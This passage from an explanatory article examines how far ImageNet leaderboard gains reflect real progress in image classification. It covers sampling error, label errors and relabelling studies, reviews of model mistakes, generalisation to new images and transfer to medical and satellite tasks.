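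The validation set has 50,000 images, so 0.1 points is 50 images. CoCa's 91.0% is 0.02 points above the next entry, Model soups at 90.98%, which is a lead of about 10 images. Even that lead is uncertain, because CoCa's score is given to only one decimal place and could have been as low as 90.95%, which would put it behind Model soups.

The images are also only a sample of the photographs that the organisers could have collected. Suppose a model would label a share p of all such photographs correctly. On a random sample of n photographs, its score typically misses p by about one standard error:

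standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 91.0% on 50,000 images, the standard error is √(0.91 × 0.09 / 50,000) = 0.00128, or about 0.13 percentage points. The score falls within two standard errors of the true accuracy in about 95% of samples, so a score of 91.0% is consistent with a true accuracy of roughly 90.7% to 91.3%.

A comparison between two models can be more precise than either model's score, because both models labelled the same images. An unusually easy set of photographs raises both scores but barely changes the gap between them. The gap depends only on the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If only the first model is right on b images and only the second is right on c images, the first leads by b − c images, with a standard error of about √(b + c).

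Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, made such a comparison on 20,000 validation images, accepting several labels per image. They compared a version of Model soups that scored 90.9% on the usual test with ViT-3B, a vision transformer that scored 89.5%. Model soups corrected 209 of ViT-3B's mistakes but made 170 new ones, giving it a lead of 39 images with a standard error of about 19.5. That lead is just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. If each model had labelled a separate sample, the standard error would have been about 27, and the same lead would have been unconvincing.

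CoCa's 10-image lead over Model soups would be equally convincing only if the two models differed on no more than 25 images. ViT-3B and Model soups differed on 379, even though they were compared on a smaller set. The order of the top two rows therefore doesn't show which model is better. But the rise from Noisy Student's 88.4% to CoCa's 91.0% amounts to about 1,300 images, far too many for sampling error to explain.

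### Why one label per image fails

Most of ImageNet's label problems arose because workers only confirmed a name that the image search had supplied. As Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, a worker who doesn't know that ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier will probably accept the wrong one. They had people examine 10,000 validation images more closely and found objects from more than one class in 2,156 of them. In 650 of those, most people thought the main object was not the labeled one.

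Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, describe an extreme case in which a photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows objects from at least 11 other ImageNet classes, including a keyboard, a monitor, a printer and a desk. Some classes are practically the same, such as "laptop" and "notebook". Others contain errors. The class "tiger cat" is supposed to mean a striped domestic cat, but many of its pictures are of tigers.

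Faulty labels can raise a score as well as lower it. Photos of tigers are labeled "tiger cat" in both the training and validation sets, so a model can learn the error in training and score higher by repeating it in validation.

### What happened when researchers relabelled the images

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the validation set to find out how much of the recent progress came from such quirks. They used six models to propose labels for each image, and kept the original label if all six models agreed with it. Five people reviewed each of the remaining 24,889 images, seeing up to eight proposed labels at a time and answering "yes", "no" or "maybe" for each. A statistical method combined their answers, allowing for each rater's error rate. The researchers discarded 3,163 images for which no label survived. On the rest of the validation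 set, a model is right if its first guess matches any accepted label. They called the new labels ReaL, for "reassessed labels".

Among the less accurate half of the models they tested, each extra point on the original labels came with 0.86 points on ReaL. Among the more accurate half, it came with only 0.51. Their scores for individual models show the change:

| Comparison | Gain on original labels | Gain on ReaL |
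|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 | 2.14 points | 1.85 points |
| FixResNeXt to Noisy Student | 2.02 points | 0.82 points |
| BiT-L to Noisy Student | 0.83 points | 0.01 points |

Noisy Student made 15% fewer errors than FixResNeXt on the original labels but only 8% fewer on ReaL, whereas ResNet-152's improvement over ResNet-50 was slightly larger on ReaL (11%, against 9% on the original labels). Better models have fewer errors left to remove, but this would affect gains on both sets of labels, so it would not by itself explain the difference. Some of the difference may come from mistakes in ReaL itself, which matter more as models improve.

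The "desktop computer" class shows how a model could gain accuracy on ImageNet without a matching improvement in vision. Pictures in this class usually also contain a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so several labels are correct. A model that chose at random among the correct labels would match the original one about 30% of the time, but Noisy Student matched it 71% of the time. It had apparently learned which of the correct labels ImageNet was likely to use.

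Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a network's predictions to flag 5,440 suspicious labels in the ImageNet validation set and had five workers check each one. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers accepted it, which gave 2,916 errors, or 5.8% of the set. This is a minimum, because nobody checked the unflagged labels. Correcting or removing the errors didn't change the ranking of the models they tested.

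The newest count of wrong labels is about twice as high. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), seven trained annotators went through the whole validation set with suggestions from AI models. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images needed more than one label. Earlier relabelling efforts had put that share between 11% and 22%, so the estimate depends heavily on how hard annotators look and what they count.

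If the 12% figure is right, a model that named only objects in the picture could match at most 88% of the original labels. Noisy Student and all the later record holders scored above 88%, so they must have matched some wrong labels. The exact limit is uncertain because the annotators were not experts on animal species.

Even so, Volkov and colleagues found that part of the recent progress remained under the new labels. On the original labels, a newer transformer called EVA-02 beat EfficientNet-L2, the network behind Noisy Student, by 1.51 points. On the new labels it led by 0.86 points, a little over half as much. Accepting any valid label makes the test easier, so the researchers also tested the models on 38,628 image crops, each containing exactly one labelled object. EVA-02 still led EfficientNet-L2 on the crops, by 0.53 points, but SigLIP 2, a model trained on image-text pairs, beat both.

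The original labels are especially unfair to models trained on other data. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested chatbot-style models that accept images, using new labels for 625 of the classes. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.4% with the original labels to 82.4% with the new ones, while EVA-02's stayed at about 90%. EVA-02 and EfficientNet-L2 kept the top two places. But on 1,894 single-label images where the new label contradicted the old one, EVA-02 came twelfth out of 13 models. InternVL3.5 came first on those images, though it ranked eleventh overall.

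### What the remaining mistakes looked like

New labels do not show how serious a model's remaining mistakes are. In 2022 Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed all 676 mistakes that ViT-3B made on the 20,000 images with several accepted labels. Five of the researchers acted as an expert panel, looking up class definitions and searching for similar images online. In one case they recognised a bridge in the background, worked out the city, and confirmed that a yellow car was a taxi, as the model had predicted. When they disagreed about an image, they discussed it and then took a majority vote.

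The reviewers decided that 298 of the 676 apparent mistakes (44%) were not clear mistakes, because the model was right, the case was unclear, or the original label was faulty. About 41% of the other 378 were "major", meaning that a person who knew the classes would find them obviously wrong, such as calling a picture of dough a jigsaw puzzle. The rest were mostly confusions between similar things, such as two breeds of dog.

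This kind of review somewhat overestimates a model's accuracy, because the panel checked only answers that had been marked wrong. It could reclassify some of those as correct, but it could not catch wrong answers that matched a wrong label. The review does show that these models failed far less often than their top-1 accuracy implied, and that they still made some bad errors.

The panel also found that 797 validation images were exact copies of training images, always with a different label. Retraining ViT-3B without those training images changed its top-1 score by only 0.1 points, so the duplicates don't explain the high scores.

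Vasudevan and colleagues then made a small test, ImageNet-M, from 68 images on which at least three of four strong models had made major mistakes. The fine-tuned CoCa got 42 right, against 19 for Model soups. The researchers had used Model soups to choose the images, but not that version of CoCa, so the comparison isn't fair, even though the lead looks much clearer than 10 images in 50,000.

Another danger of choosing images that models get wrong is that many of them have bad labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a larger collection of images that earlier models misclassified, and traced 5,646 of them to the validation set. The ReaL raters had rejected every proposed label for 39% of these, compared with 6% of the validation set as a whole. This should be less of a problem for ImageNet-M, because experts checked every image.

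### Evidence that the gains were real

Developers had reused the same validation images for years. If this had made models good only at those images, later models should have done worse than expected on new ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building a new set of 10,000 images. They took photographs from Flickr, one of ImageNet's original sources, that were uploaded at around the same time as the originals. Mechanical Turk workers then checked them, following nearly the same instructions used for ImageNet.

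Every model did worse, mostly by 11 to 14 points. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line predicted the new scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

By this formula, a model with 75% on the old images should get about 63.1% on the new ones, and a model with 80% should get 68.6%. A five-point lead on the old images thus grew to about 5.5 points on the new ones. If later models had merely adapted to the old images, one would expect the lead to shrink.

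Recht and colleagues thought the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the images that workers had most often accepted, scores were about two points higher than on the original set. Labels may also partly explain the lower scores on the new images. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) reports that about 48% of the new images have more than one valid label, compared with 16% of the original images, although different teams produced the two sets of labels.

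The order was less stable among models with similar scores. The model that ranked first on the old images ranked third on the new ones, and the model that ranked fourth moved up to first. The test included no models above 83% accuracy, so it can't show whether the gains from 83% to 91% were equally sound.

Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) studied more recent models in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*. They wrote a program that sorts mistakes by likely cause and ran it on 962 models. The program first removes acceptable answers, such as "tusker" for an African elephant. It then identifies excusable mistakes, such as confusing two similar instruments or naming an object that often appears alongside the correct one. Any remaining mistakes count as severe failures.

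As top-1 accuracy rose, severe failures made up a smaller share of the mistakes. For man-made objects, this share fell about three times as fast once accuracy passed roughly 80%. The better models were therefore making fewer and less serious mistakes, which is strong evidence that the later gains were not just from matching labels.

The result depends on the program's explanations of the models' mistakes. When it explained one of ViT-3B's mistakes, its explanation matched the human panel's 73% of the time, and it always chose the least serious explanation available. Vasudevan and colleagues had found no clear evidence that major errors disappear first as models improve, but they had reviewed only two models in full. The larger sample of models is better suited to detecting a gradual trend.

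### Whether the gains carried over to other tasks

All of this evidence concerns ImageNet's own photographs or others much like them. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tested whether models that scored higher on ImageNet also did better at practical tasks. They took 19 models with ImageNet scores from 57% to 83% and trained each one further on six datasets collected for specific purposes.

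Among models scoring above 70% on ImageNet, each extra ImageNet point came with 0.29 points on identifying proteins in microscope images and 0.11 on recognising animals in camera-trap photographs. It came with 0.05 points or less on the other four tasks, which were detecting skin cancer, grading diabetic eye disease, diagnosing diseased cassava leaves and classifying land use from satellite pictures.

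The satellite task was too easy to show much difference between models, since nearly all of them scored above 98.5%. The eye disease task left room for improvement, but newer ImageNet designs didn't improve the results. Fang and colleagues reached 0.896 with a network called Inception-ResNet v2, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the doctors' grades. The winner of a public competition reached 0.927 with the same network by training it differently.

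Earlier work had found that ImageNet gains did carry over to 12 other datasets, but all of those consisted of pictures from the web. ImageNet therefore seems to have measured progress on web photographs and to have been a poor guide to medical or satellite images, though this may be less true of the last record holders. When Fang and colleagues tried CLIP, a model trained on image-text pairs from the web, its largest version beat all 19 models on most of the tasks. CoCa, one of those last record holders, also learned from image-text pairs, so its gains may have carried over better than those of the older designs, but Fang and colleagues didn't test it.

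### The conditions for a wider claim

Whether an ImageNet gain counts as progress therefore depends on what one wants to claim. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) uses ideas from the theory of psychological testing to set out what must hold for each kind of claim.

| Claim about a model's score or rank | Conditions |
|---|---|
| It holds for new images of the same kind | The test images are independent of the model, randomly drawn and numerous enough |
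| It holds on other image-classification tests | Results are similar for related tasks and other sources of images, and other ways of scoring give compatible results |
| It holds for image classification in general | The test captures what the task involves, its images represent the classes well, and its score reflects success |

ImageNet does not fully meet these conditions. After years of reuse, the models are not independent of the test images, and a single label per image is a poor measure of success. Absolute scores also vary widely from one set of images to another. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is much stronger evidence of which models are better than of how accurate they are. They cite a 2026 study by Salaudeen and Hardt, who took six learning algorithms that had raised ImageNet scores, trained them on a different collection, ImageNot, and found similar gains.

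The leaderboard is good evidence that CoCa classifies everyday photographs better than AlexNet. It is much weaker evidence that CoCa gets 91% of them right, and almost no evidence that CoCa is better than Model soups. Even a large lead on ImageNet needs separate confirmation for medical or satellite images.
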